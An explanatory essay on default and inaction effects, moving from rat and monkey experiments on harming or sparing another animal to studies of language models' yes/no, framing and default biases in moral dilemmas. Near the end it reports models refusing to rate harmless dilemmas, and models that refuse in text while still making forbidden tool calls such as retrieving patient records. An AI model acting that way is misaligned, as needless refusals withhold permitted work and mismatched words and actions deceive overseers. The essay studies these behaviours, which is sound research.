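A researcher can make inaction less attractive by giving an animal two levers, each with its own result. But a preference for one side could distort the choices, as it could with the dogs in the thought experiment. Suppose a rat presses the left lever on 80% of trials and the right lever on the rest, whatever the levers do. It will seem to choose safety 80% of the time if the safe lever is always on the left, but only 20% of the time if it is always on the right. If the researcher puts the safe lever on each side equally often and marks it with a light, the rat will choose it 50% of the time, which correctly shows no preference for safety.

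Animals can also get stuck repeating a response. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggest that this happened to some of their human participants, who may have won early on by pressing and never learned that waiting worked better. In a two-lever box, a rat that happened to press the safe lever first and kept pressing it would score 100% as long as the safe lever stayed in the same place. A researcher who moves the safe lever unpredictably can tell whether the rat is following the light or repeating the same choice.

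An animal that keeps changing levers after shocks may be unsure of the rule, so an even split between the levers would be poor evidence that it doesn't care which result it gets. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, people changed their response after a bad result more often when avoiding shocks than when trying to win. Those who switched more on the shock trials were also less accurate on them.

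A rat given two levers may also freeze and press neither. Imagine 100 trials in which a rat presses the safe lever 48 times, presses the harmful one 12 times and does nothing 40 times. It presses the safe lever on 80% of the trials in which it responds, but on only 48% of all trials. If a shock followed every missed trial, freezing would look like a choice of harm, but the rat would have a third option, which may be better than either lever, if missed trials had no consequence.

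The rats that learned to press a lever to protect themselves from shocks show why researchers should report missed trials separately. They missed an average of one trial in 12, which is too few to have much effect on a comparison between two levers, whereas missing 40 in 100 could easily reverse the result. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* tested people with signals for which the correct response was to press left, press right or do nothing. Before giving animals a choice that matters, a researcher could train them on all three responses and check whether they can hold back when that is correct and press when it isn't.

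## Animals whose lever presses hurt another animal

In the animal experiments described so far, a rat that froze or pressed the wrong lever hurt only itself. Researchers have also put a second animal in danger and recorded whether the first one spared it. In some experiments the first animal could spare the other by stopping, in others by switching to a different lever, and in others only by starting to press. A frightened rat tends to keep still, so it will look kind in experiments where stopping is enough and callous in those where it has to press.

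### Stopping

In the best-known of these experiments, it isn't clear that a rat could spare its neighbour a shock. According to Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, the psychologist Russell Church connected a rat's food lever to the electrified floor of another rat's cage, and the first rat gave up its food rather than press. Scientific American's *Do Animals Feel Empathy?* instead describes a rat that, while pressing, saw its neighbour receive a shock. The summary in Church's 1959 paper, *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, fits the second account better, because it mentions pressing during another rat's pain but no link from the press to the shock. If there was no link, a rat that stopped pressing lost food without helping its neighbour.

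At first, any drop in pressing soon wore off. Church then gave some rats six one-second shocks, each after 30 seconds of shock to another rat. Afterwards, these rats pressed far less whenever another rat was in pain. The drop faded gradually but was still measurable after ten days. Rats that had received shocks unconnected with another rat's pain showed a smaller drop, and rats that had received no shocks showed no such drop.

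This pattern suggests the other rat's squeals had become a warning. A rat that expects to be hurt has a reason to stop what it is doing, whether or not it cares about its neighbour. Pigeons also get used to a neighbour's pain. In *An experimental analysis of "empathic" response*, every bird responded less while the bird next to it reacted to shocks, but the effect shrank with repetition.

*Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* (1980) describes two experiments on why rats react to another rat's distress. The results supported conditioning, in which a rat learns that another's distress predicts pain, and sensitization, in which a strong stimulus makes an animal more reactive in general. They gave no clear evidence of concern for the other rat.

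### Why a pause is harder to interpret than a switch

A rat with one lever may stop pressing because it is avoiding harm to its neighbour, too frightened to move, or busy watching. A second lever that gives food without a shock helps separate these reasons. The table shows two ways an imaginary rat might change its behaviour.

| | Presses on the shock lever | Presses on the safe lever | Share on the shock lever |
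|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shocks | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| The rat is frightened and presses half as often | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| The rat avoids shocking its neighbour | 10 | 50 | 17% |

If the rat had only the shock lever, it would press less whether it was afraid or avoiding harm to the other animal. With two levers, fear reduces the total number of presses without changing the shock lever's share of them, while avoiding harm lowers that share.

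A rat can appear to avoid the shock lever when it is only flustered and pressing at random. If it started by choosing that lever 67% of the time, random pressing will bring the rate down towards 50%. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that witnesses the same distress but cannot affect it.

### Switching

In *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, Masserman, Wechkin and Terris (1964) trained 15 monkeys to pull two chains for food, then set one chain to also shock another monkey. Ten of the 15 came to prefer the harmless chain, although it brought them half as much food. Of the other five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for 12. Monkeys were more likely to spare the other monkey if they knew it or had been shocked themselves.

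The two monkeys that went hungry are weaker evidence than the ten that switched, even though they gave up more food. They could have spared the other monkey and still eaten by pulling the harmless chain. They may have been too frightened to go near either chain, or may not have worked out which one was safe.

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, gave 24 rats a choice between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. One lever was harder to press. After recording which lever each rat preferred, the researchers set that lever to give a one-second shock to a rat in the next compartment. For three days, each rat then made 20 free choices a day and completed four forced trials, with only one lever available, so that it experienced the results of both.

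Nine of the 24 rats moved away from the shock lever by more than chance could easily explain, cutting their use of it by between 25% and 80%. Habit alone doesn't explain why the other 15 didn't, because they changed levers about as readily as the nine when the researchers turned off the shocks and offered three pellets for pressing the less popular lever.

The researchers also tested other groups under different conditions.

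| Condition | Rats tested | Rats that clearly switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks the neighbour | 24 | 9 |
| No shocks | 14 | 1 |
| Shocks come whichever lever the rat presses | 8 | 0 |
| Chooser has never had a shock itself | 14 | 2 |
| Neighbour is a stranger | 12 | 2 |
| Shock lever gives two pellets, safe lever one | 7 | 3 |
| Shock lever gives three pellets, safe lever one | 11 | 0 |

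The third row is a control group for the possibility that choosers switched levers only because they were flustered. The neighbours in this group received the same sequences of shocks as the neighbours of eight strong switchers and showed similar distress, but the timing of the shocks was unrelated to the chooser's presses. General arousal should have disturbed these choosers' preferences too, but none of them clearly switched.

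The choosers in every group that heard or saw a neighbour's shocks had already been shocked themselves, except in the fourth row's group. Without that experience, rats showed no significant shift on average. The difference between experienced and inexperienced rats was clear only on the first day of shocks, and Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues advise caution about it. But it agrees with the monkey results and with Church's finding that a rat's own shocks changed how it reacted to another rat's.

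As a group, the rats used the shock lever less even when it gave two pellets and the safe lever gave one, but not when it gave three. These groups had only seven and 11 rats, so the exact reward at which their behavior changes is uncertain.

Habit also mattered. Another 21 rats practised for about 480 extra trials, until they strongly preferred one lever. As a group, they did not shift away from that lever when it began to shock a neighbour. This resembles status quo bias more than omission bias, because the rats had to press a lever whether they kept to their habit or changed.

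In a further experiment, the researchers injected a drug into the anterior cingulate cortex to temporarily silence neurons there. This region near the front of the brain contains cells that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it witnesses another's pain. The 11 rats that received the drug kept using the shock lever, while 12 that received salt water used it less. The drug did not noticeably change how much the rats froze, so they weren't just calmer or more mobile. But only 13 of these rats were tested on switching levers for extra food, too few to rule out a small loss of flexibility. The drug was also active from the first session, so the experiment can't show whether the region matters for noticing the harm, learning which lever causes it or acting on that knowledge.

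### What the rats were avoiding

A rat's change of lever shows that the shock to its neighbour affected its choice, but not why the rat minded the shock. Rats also change levers to avoid loud noises or bright light. The neighbour's squeals may be unpleasant in the same way, or may remind the rat of its own shocks and make it fear for its safety. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues think selfish motives like these could explain all their results.

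The comparison with shocks at unrelated times doesn't rule this out, because those rats could not have reduced the squeals by changing levers. Some evidence does count against the simplest version, in which louder squeals drive the rat away, because neither the loudness of the squeals nor how much the neighbour froze predicted which rats would switch. The chooser's own reaction predicted switching better. On the first day, rats that later switched were slower to collect their food after shocking the neighbour and left the food tray sooner.

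A rat's motive matters less when comparing two ways of presenting a choice than when deciding whether rats are altruistic. A rat has a reason to choose the safe lever whether it dislikes squeals or feels sorry for its neighbour. If changing the format made the rat choose that lever less often, the format would have affected what happened to the neighbour.

### Acting

In *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat*, Rice and Gainer (1962) hung a rat in a harness with its feet off the floor. If it didn't squeal and wriggle, they prodded it with a sharp pencil. A second rat could lower it by pressing a bar. For comparison, other rats could press a bar to lower a plastic foam block.

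Half of the 40 rats had earlier learned to press the bar to avoid a shock to themselves, and had then gone without shocks until they stopped pressing. The other half had no training. Each rat spent 50 minutes in the box, spread over five sessions.

| Average presses per rat | Hanging rat | Hanging block |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to press | 14.7 | 0.8 |
| Untrained | 17.6 | 5.4 |

The earlier training can't explain these results, since the untrained rats pressed most. Curiosity about the bar can't explain them either, since every group had the bar. Rats with a hanging neighbour also pressed more as the sessions went on, and they often pressed promptly when the neighbour squeaked after a quiet spell.

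Even so, the rats did nothing most of the time. In training, each press lowered the block for 15 seconds. If each press also lowered the hanging rat for 15 seconds, 17.6 presses gave it about four and a half minutes on the floor out of 50. An observer who watched for a random ten seconds would have had about a 1 in 17 chance of seeing a press, and might have concluded that the rat was indifferent.

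The block was a poor substitute for a rat because it was silent and still. Rice and Gainer acknowledged that distress calls might upset the listening rat, or that another rat's presence might make it more active and so lead it to press more. They planned a comparison with a rat that wasn't hanging. Lavery and Foley (1963), in *Altruism or arousal in the rat?*, got similar pressing when they replaced the distressed rat with noise. A rat that presses when it hears noise may be trying to stop the sound, or may just be agitated and hit the bar more often. Neither explanation requires the rat to understand that another animal is in trouble.

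But greater agitation may not lead to more pressing. In *Aiding behavior vs. fear in the albino rat* (Rice, 1964), 58 rats witnessed another rat receiving shocks, which they could end by pressing a bar. They didn't press, and they showed clear signs of fear. They reacted the same way to recorded squeaks alone. A likely explanation is that mild distress gets a rat moving while stronger fear holds it still, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The rats' fear does make it hard to attribute their failure to help to indifference.

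In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Peggy Mason and their colleagues tested rats with a door instead of a bar. They shut one rat in a small container that a second rat could open from outside. Scientific American's *Jailbreak Rat* reports that 23 of 30 rats learned to free the trapped one. When the free rat could also open a container of chocolate, it usually opened both containers and shared the chocolate.

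In a 2011 interview on the radio programme Science Friday, the host asked Mason whether the rats were only trying to stop annoying noise from the trapped rat. She said that the team had recorded ultrasonic alarm calls in only 13% of sessions, and that rats also opened the door in sessions without any. Her reply answers the noise explanation well, but a rat could still be reacting to a smell or to the sight of the other one struggling, or be looking for company. The seven rats that didn't learn to open the door were not necessarily indifferent.

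### What happened if the animal did nothing

The experiments differ in what an animal must do to help another, and in what happens to the other animal if the first does not respond.

| Experiment | How to spare the other animal | Result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Masserman, Wechkin and Terris | Pull the harmless chain or neither | No shock |
| Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues | Press the safe lever or neither | No shock |
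| Rice and Gainer | Press the bar | The other rat stays hanging |
| Rice | Press the bar | The shock continues |
| Bartal, Mason and colleagues | Open the door | The other rat stays trapped |

The experiments in the rows differ in both the harm and the training, so comparing them doesn't show that rats are readier to refrain from harm than to prevent it. The rats in the two-lever experiment got food for pressing either lever, while those that could lower or free another rat got no food for helping.

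No known study has varied the default while holding the harm constant. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment close to the two-button case. Hess and colleagues gave rats one lever that delivered food and shocked a neighbour, and another that did neither. Females tended to give more shocks than males, a difference that Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had not found when both levers gave food. A researcher could compare these rats with others that had only the harmful lever and could spare the neighbour only by not pressing it. But a rat has little reason to press a lever that does nothing, so fewer presses on it wouldn't show that the rat wanted to cause harm.

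Keeping the food on both levers would work better. A missed trial would have no effect on the neighbour in one group and would bring the same shock as the harmful lever in the other. Some rats would probably miss enough trials for the difference to matter. In the experiment by Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues, six of the 24 rats missed trials once the shocks began (1, 1, 2, 10, 20 and 32 of their 60 free choices), although they had up to 400 seconds to press. The rat that missed 32 spared its neighbour more than half the time by not pressing, but would have hurt it on those same trials if a miss had brought a shock.

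## Language models given the same dilemma in different words

A language model can refuse to choose, which leaves a researcher with the same problem as a missed trial. But models are easier to study than rats or people in one way, because a researcher can send each version of a dilemma in a fresh session, so that the model has no record of the other. A person who has just answered one version will remember it when the reworded one arrives. However, a thousand replies from one model are more like one person answering a thousand times than like a survey of a thousand people.

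### Inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which all have newer successors. Each person and model answered 22 problems. In 13 of them, a moral rule conflicted with the better overall result, and in the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

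The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, adds that they endorsed inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore can't fully explain their answers, though it could in the trolley problem.

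A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a habit of saying "no". Suppose a researcher asks a model "Do you divert the train?" in one session and "Do you let the train continue?" in another. A model that favours inaction should answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A model that leans towards the word "no" will answer no to both, so its decision about the train depends on which question it gets.

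Cheung and her co-authors used rewordings like these in a second, preregistered study. It included 490 people according to the first preprint, and 474 according to the abstract of a later version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The models again leaned towards inaction. Unlike people, most models also leaned towards "no", with GPT-4o the exception in the first preprint. A third study, with 491 people, also found both tendencies in models, using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

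The fourth study tested whether the biases come from training. Developers first train a model to predict text. To turn it into a chatbot, they then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't seem to cause the biases, but something about fine-tuning for chat may.

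This evidence comes from one family of models, and it doesn't identify which part of the chatbot training was responsible. A model without fine-tuning may also show no bias in either direction because its answers are erratic. That explanation is less plausible for Centaur, which learned from the answers of people in experiments.

### The same outcomes with the default reversed

Thirteen dilemmas are too few to show much about any one model. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 pairs of dilemmas. The two versions in each pair have the same possible outcomes but different defaults, as in the stories Gawronski's group used with people. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the model has to say whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In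 the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop them.

Answering no to both questions leaves the deer suffering in one version and dead in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, two yeses as action bias, and one yes and one no as a consistent view about the deer. The table shows eight of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
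|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Every model answered no to both questions in some pairs, and Lee and colleagues call omission bias "pervasive". But Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o answered yes to both more often than no to both, so they leaned slightly or strongly towards action. In each of the three model families with a smaller and a larger version, the larger one answered no to both in fewer pairs.

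The percentages come from unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues gave 657 usable pairs to five copies of one model, each instructed to reason from a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, and kept the pairs on which the copies disagreed. In the main group of eight models, double noes averaged about 30% on the selected pairs and about 17% on pairs drawn at random from the full set.

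A more serious problem with reading a double no as omission bias is that "no" always means inaction in these questions. A model that leans towards the word "no" therefore gets the same score as one that leans towards doing nothing. GPT-4o's results give some reason to suspect that a preference for the word contributes to the double noes. GPT-4o was the exception to the "no" bias in the preprint by Cheung and her co-authors, and it has the lowest rate of double noes here.

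Some of the stories also give a reason to leave things alone. In one, a person owes money to a relative and has either not started to repay it or has scheduled a bank transfer for the next morning. Canceling the transfer would reverse a decision the person has already made, and stopping the friend with the deer would overrule someone who is ready to act. For these reasons, someone could answer no in both versions without disliking action.

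Reasoning before answering had a large effect, but not always in the same direction. Lee and colleagues tried several instructions on their main group of eight models.

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a general moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
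| Give a tentative answer, then argue against it | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Give a tentative answer, then imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The last instruction nearly doubled the rate of double noes, even though it points out exactly what changes between the two versions. With it, Llama 3.1 8B answered no to both versions in 96% of pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model gives a tentative answer first and then defends it in its later reasoning. The table is consistent with that explanation, but they didn't test the same instructions without the tentative answer.

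Step-by-step reasoning also helped less than the drop from 30% to 14% suggests. Lee and colleagues followed up 517 cases in which a model had first answered no to both questions. After step-by-step reasoning, the answers became consistent in 52% of these cases and stayed the same in 34%. In the other 14%, the model answered yes to both questions, which is just as inconsistent.

### Separating a judgment from the form of the answer

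Other researchers had already found that small changes in the form of a question alter models' answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether an earlier generation of models tended to agree with survey questions, as people sometimes do. The models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. When the researchers replaced the neutral letters A and B with "yes" and "no" in English, the number of answers equivalent to B rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.

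*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows that changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about how closely models' moral judgments match people's could not be upheld. Their result shows that the experiments behind those claims couldn't separate a moral preference from a preference for a label or a position, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

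Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate the two. The study used 20 dilemmas, nearly all word for word from Cheung and her co-authors, and ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. Several of the models ran at more than one level of reasoning. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, changing only that one verb. The bias is then

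bias = chance of "yes" to approving − chance of "no" to opposing

A model with a firm view scores zero. If it favours the action, for example, both chances are 1. A model that always answers no scores −1 (0 − 1), and one that always answers yes scores +1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, so it said "no" to nearly everything. Huang also reversed the order of the two answers in the prompt and found that −0.70 of the score came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards whichever answer came last. If the prompt had listed "no" first, the two biases would have opposed each other and the score would have been −0.70 + 0.21, or −0.49. Extended reasoning moved the original score 0.70 closer to zero.

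Lee and colleagues asked the same model to answer only yes or no. It answered no to both questions in 17.9% of their pairs and yes to both in 0.5%. Given what Huang found, much of that imbalance could come from the word "no" itself rather than from a preference for inaction.

GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias score of −0.08 at its lowest level of reasoning, which is close to zero and could easily be chance. But when Huang used A and B to stand for yes and no, and swapped which letter meant which, the model leaned towards whichever letter meant yes, by 0.42 on the same scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.58). That lean fell to 0.22 at the highest level of reasoning Huang tried on this model.

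Luna's lean toward "yes" seems to depend on one particular way of asking the question. The lean was 0.42 when Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang instead reworded the whole question, as Cheung and her co-authors had done, and the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, with none of the estimates clearly different from zero.

Newer models are not consistently more or less biased than older ones. Every bias that Huang measured was small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, but the word, the position and the label all influenced the same model's answers when its reasoning was switched off. GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no bias from the word even without reasoning.

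The models' judgments of the dilemmas seemed fairly stable. When Huang asked for numerical ratings, the models gave broadly similar ones even as the wording and direction of the scale changed. When models instead stated a decision in their own words, 97.5% of replies gave one clear course of action, and these decisions agreed well with the ratings (the typical correlation was 0.87). Much of the inconsistency therefore arises when a model has to express a decision as "yes" or "no".

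Cheung and her co-authors reported that models lean towards a particular word and towards inaction. These tests of newer models measure only the first tendency, because Huang did not compare acting with refraining. Lee and colleagues do make that comparison in several newer models, but their questions mix the two tendencies.

### The red and blue game in two wordings

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a version of the red and blue button question, with red as option A and blue as option B. Every model answered each of two wordings 20 times, for 1,640 replies per wording.

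One wording addresses the reader directly. It states that every living human must choose, that "If you choose option A, you will survive", and that a reader who chooses B will die if less than half of people choose it. Another wording describes what happens to the whole group. If more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives.

Models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the personal wording and 68.8% of replies to the group wording. The table shows results for all 82 models together and for six of the 11 families.

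| Family | Models | B, personal wording | B, group wording | Refused, personal wording | Refused, group wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 2% | 9% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 14% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| All 82 models | 82 | 4.3% | 68.8% | 6% | 10% |

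All 11 model families chose B more often in the group wording, though DeepSeek's change was small enough to be chance. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the other changes because they treat 20 replies from one model as independent. Wang and Zhang set the models to vary their replies very little, so many of the 20 are probably near copies. The results are still strong evidence that the wording mattered, because all 11 families shifted in the same direction.

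Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent. The payoffs match except when exactly half choose B. In that case, a person who chose B survives under the personal wording, but the group wording doesn't specify the outcome. That difference is too small to explain a rise of more than 64 points.

The wordings differ much more in what they state directly. The group wording says that everyone can survive, but the reader has to infer that A is safe. The personal wording says that A is safe but not what happens to anyone else. The reader has to work out that the same rule applies to other people before seeing any altruistic reason to choose B, and a model that immediately answers with one letter may not make that inference.

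Another weakness is that Wang and Zhang always labelled the safe option A. A preference for the letter A can't explain the rise by itself, because the letters were the same in both wordings. But it could have lowered both percentages, so 68.8% is a poor estimate of how many models would choose the blue button. Its closeness to YouGov's 64% for people therefore means little.

The sentences also come in a different order. The rules end with the reader's death in the personal wording and with everyone surviving in the group wording. If models give more weight to whatever comes last, the order alone could explain some of the change.

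Neither wording offers the option of doing nothing. The group wording omits the sentence saying that everyone must choose, but it gives no outcome for people who abstain. This makes the experiment closer to the Pirate Wires version, which keeps both buttons, than to the blender version. It shows how much a description can change models' answers when the default stays the same.

An altruist could reasonably answer the two wordings differently, just as she could press the blue button and stay out of the blender, though Wang and Zhang treat the change as a vulnerability. A model that expected other voters to answer as these 82 models did would be right to choose A in the personal wording. But the results don't show that the models reasoned this way.

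In the group wording, 25.4% of the 362 replies with visible reasoning chose B, compared with 81.1% of the other 1,278. Refusals can't explain the gap, because even if all 166 came from the reasoning group, B's share of the remaining replies in that group would be 47%. In the personal wording, 0.3% of replies with visible reasoning chose B, compared with 5.4% of those without.

Replies with reasoning therefore depended less on the wording, mainly because they chose the safe option more often under both wordings. Step-by-step reasoning also made answers more consistent in the pairs that Lee and colleagues used. But Wang and Zhang didn't randomly assign which replies would include reasoning, so the gap they found could reflect differences between models. Consistent answers also don't necessarily show concern for others, since a model that always chose A would be consistent too.

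The study can't test whether isolation makes models more sensitive to wording, though this was another of its aims. None of its models could communicate, so there is no group to compare the isolated ones with.

### Pre-filled answers

The button wordings don't suggest that either answer is already selected. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, added a pre-filled answer to two games about shared resources. Each player's result depends on what the others do, as in the button question, but no one dies in either game. They tested seven models: GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

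In the extraction game, four players each take up to 30 tokens from a common stock. The stock loses value as the group takes more, so the group does best if each player takes about 11 or 12. A selfish player who expects the others to be equally selfish takes about 18. In the contribution game, four players each hold 50 units of money and can give up to 30. If their gifts total at least 60, everyone keeps what is in their private account. Otherwise, everyone loses 90% of it.

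The researchers added a line that named a value, such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences about it. They measured the *net pull* of the pre-filled value:

net pull = chance of the value when pre-filled − chance of the value with nothing pre-filled

If a model picks 26 in 5% of cases when nothing is pre-filled and in 60% when 26 is pre-filled, the net pull is 0.55. The researchers did not need repeated replies to estimate these chances, because next-word probabilities are available for all seven models. The table shows the average net pull for each sentence.

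| What the sentence says about the value | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| It has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| It is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Defaults had the least influence in both games under the permissive sentence, which invites the model to select whatever it prefers. In the extraction game, this sentence weakened the influence of helpful and harmful defaults alike. The wording could move a single model from one extreme to the other. When 18 was pre-filled, Llama 3.3 gave it a probability of at least 0.99 under three of the sentences and 0.00 under the permissive one.

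Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than which model is used, but their results for the contribution game don't fit this well. Gemma 4 had a net pull of zero under all four sentences, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed between 0.55 and 0.66, so the model was a better guide to net pull there than the sentence. A model's susceptibility can also depend on the game. Under the neutral first sentence, GPT-5.4's net pull was 0.63 for extraction and 0.04 for contributions.

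The pull was stronger when the pre-filled value differed from the model's usual favourite, at 0.58 compared with 0.25 in the extraction game. This need not mean that models defer more when they disagree. In the simple model used earlier for organ donation, where k is the share who accept any default and n the share who choose the option without one, the net pull is

k + (1 − k)n − n = k(1 − n)

For a value that a model almost never picks, n is close to zero and the net pull is about k. If k is 0.58 throughout, a value that the model already picks 57% of the time would have a net pull of 0.58 × 0.43, or 0.25. A popular value has less room to rise, which could explain the whole difference.

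A pre-filled value isn't strictly a default, because the models had to write a number even to accept it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students couldn't accept theirs by staying silent either. Some of the effect may also come from merely mentioning a number. A prompt that included 26 for an unrelated reason would have tested this. The GPT models also answered with their reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

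*AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, by Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), reports that models acting as agents, which carry out tasks for a user, respond to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. Montero-Porras and colleagues say that study found the effects could be much larger than in people. Their own comparison with people is mixed. In an earlier experiment with the extraction game, a pre-filled 11 lowered people's average choice by 1.5 tokens and the models' by 5.5. A pre-filled 23 raised people's choices by 5.4 tokens but the models' by only 3.3.

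### Replies that choose neither option

Wang and Zhang counted refusals in the total when they calculated percentages, which obscures how completely the Claude models' choices changed between wordings. Of 280 Claude replies to the personal wording, 210 chose A and 70 refused. Of 280 replies to the group wording, 200 chose B and 80 refused. B's published share for the group wording is therefore 71%, although every reply that named a letter chose B. B would get the same share if every refusal counted as a choice of A, which nothing in the prompt justifies. Across all 82 models, leaving refusals out raises B's share in the group wording from 68.8% to 76.5%.

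Leaving out refusals could also bias the results, because the models that refuse might have chosen differently from the rest. Wang and Zhang publish their counts only by model family, so a reader can't tell whether a few Claude models always refused or many sometimes did.

Some researchers press models to choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that an AI has no personal feelings or moral preferences. In those cases, the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking the model to pick one of the options. This gives a complete set of answers, but some come only after a second request. Lee and colleagues forbade refusals in the original instructions, but still had to drop 11 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 218 pairs because they couldn't read an answer in both replies.

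Refusals can also depend on settings unrelated to the dilemma. About 4% of the replies in Huang's main data were refusals or otherwise flagged as unusable, most of them to two versions of a story about a vet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the vet's options when its reasoning was off or set to low effort. With a fixed allowance for reasoning, it refused none of the 480.

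## How to test an AI system's choices when inaction is an option

Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals to rate the vet's options had no consequences, because nothing in the story depended on its answer. Refusals can have consequences when a model works as an agent with tools. A *tool* is a function the model can use, such as sending an email or moving money. The model writes a structured request (a *tool call*), and other software carries it out. If a model controls a railway junction and refuses to answer while a train approaches, the train will still take one of the tracks.

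### Six kinds of inaction

A model can fail to act for reasons that have little to do with the outcomes. The table lists six kinds of inaction for a model in charge of a junction, each with a consequence that a researcher could state in the prompt.

| What happens | Possible cause | Consequence to state |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is empty | A software fault | The system asks again |
| The model refuses | An objection to the task or to both outcomes | The train stays on its route |
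| The model asks a question | Missing information, or a need for approval | An operator answers while the train keeps moving |
| The model ends its turn, stating that it will leave the junction alone | A decision to wait | The train stays on its route |
| The text describes a tool call, but the software receives none | A formatting error | The system reports the error and the model can try again |
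| Time runs out | Long reasoning or a slow connection | The train stays on its route |

Other consequences would also work, provided the prompt mentions them. Each kind of inaction also needs its own count, because published tests classify even blank replies differently. The instructions for judging refusals in *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, count a blank reply as a refusal, while *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a non-refusal. A fault that produced many blank replies would raise the refusal rate in the first test and lower it in the second.

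A model may also say it can't do something because it lacks the right tool, which is different from objecting to the action. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful or not allowed. Without that rule, a model could seem more cautious in chat than with tools just because it had no way to act in chat.

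Sometimes a model fails to act because of the software that connects it to its tools, and it would be wrong to score that as a decision to do nothing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with one such program and 93.5% with another. The study also examined 469 runs in which commercial models gave a wrong answer without any tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written both an action and a final answer in the same reply, but the software gave priority to the answer and ended the run before carrying out the action.

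A model can also refuse in words and still act. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests for forbidden actions such as retrieving patient records. All six sometimes refused in the text and made the forbidden tool call in the same run. The refusals come from the last message of each run, so in some cases the model may have objected only after making the call. Either way, a researcher who read only the text would have recorded inaction.

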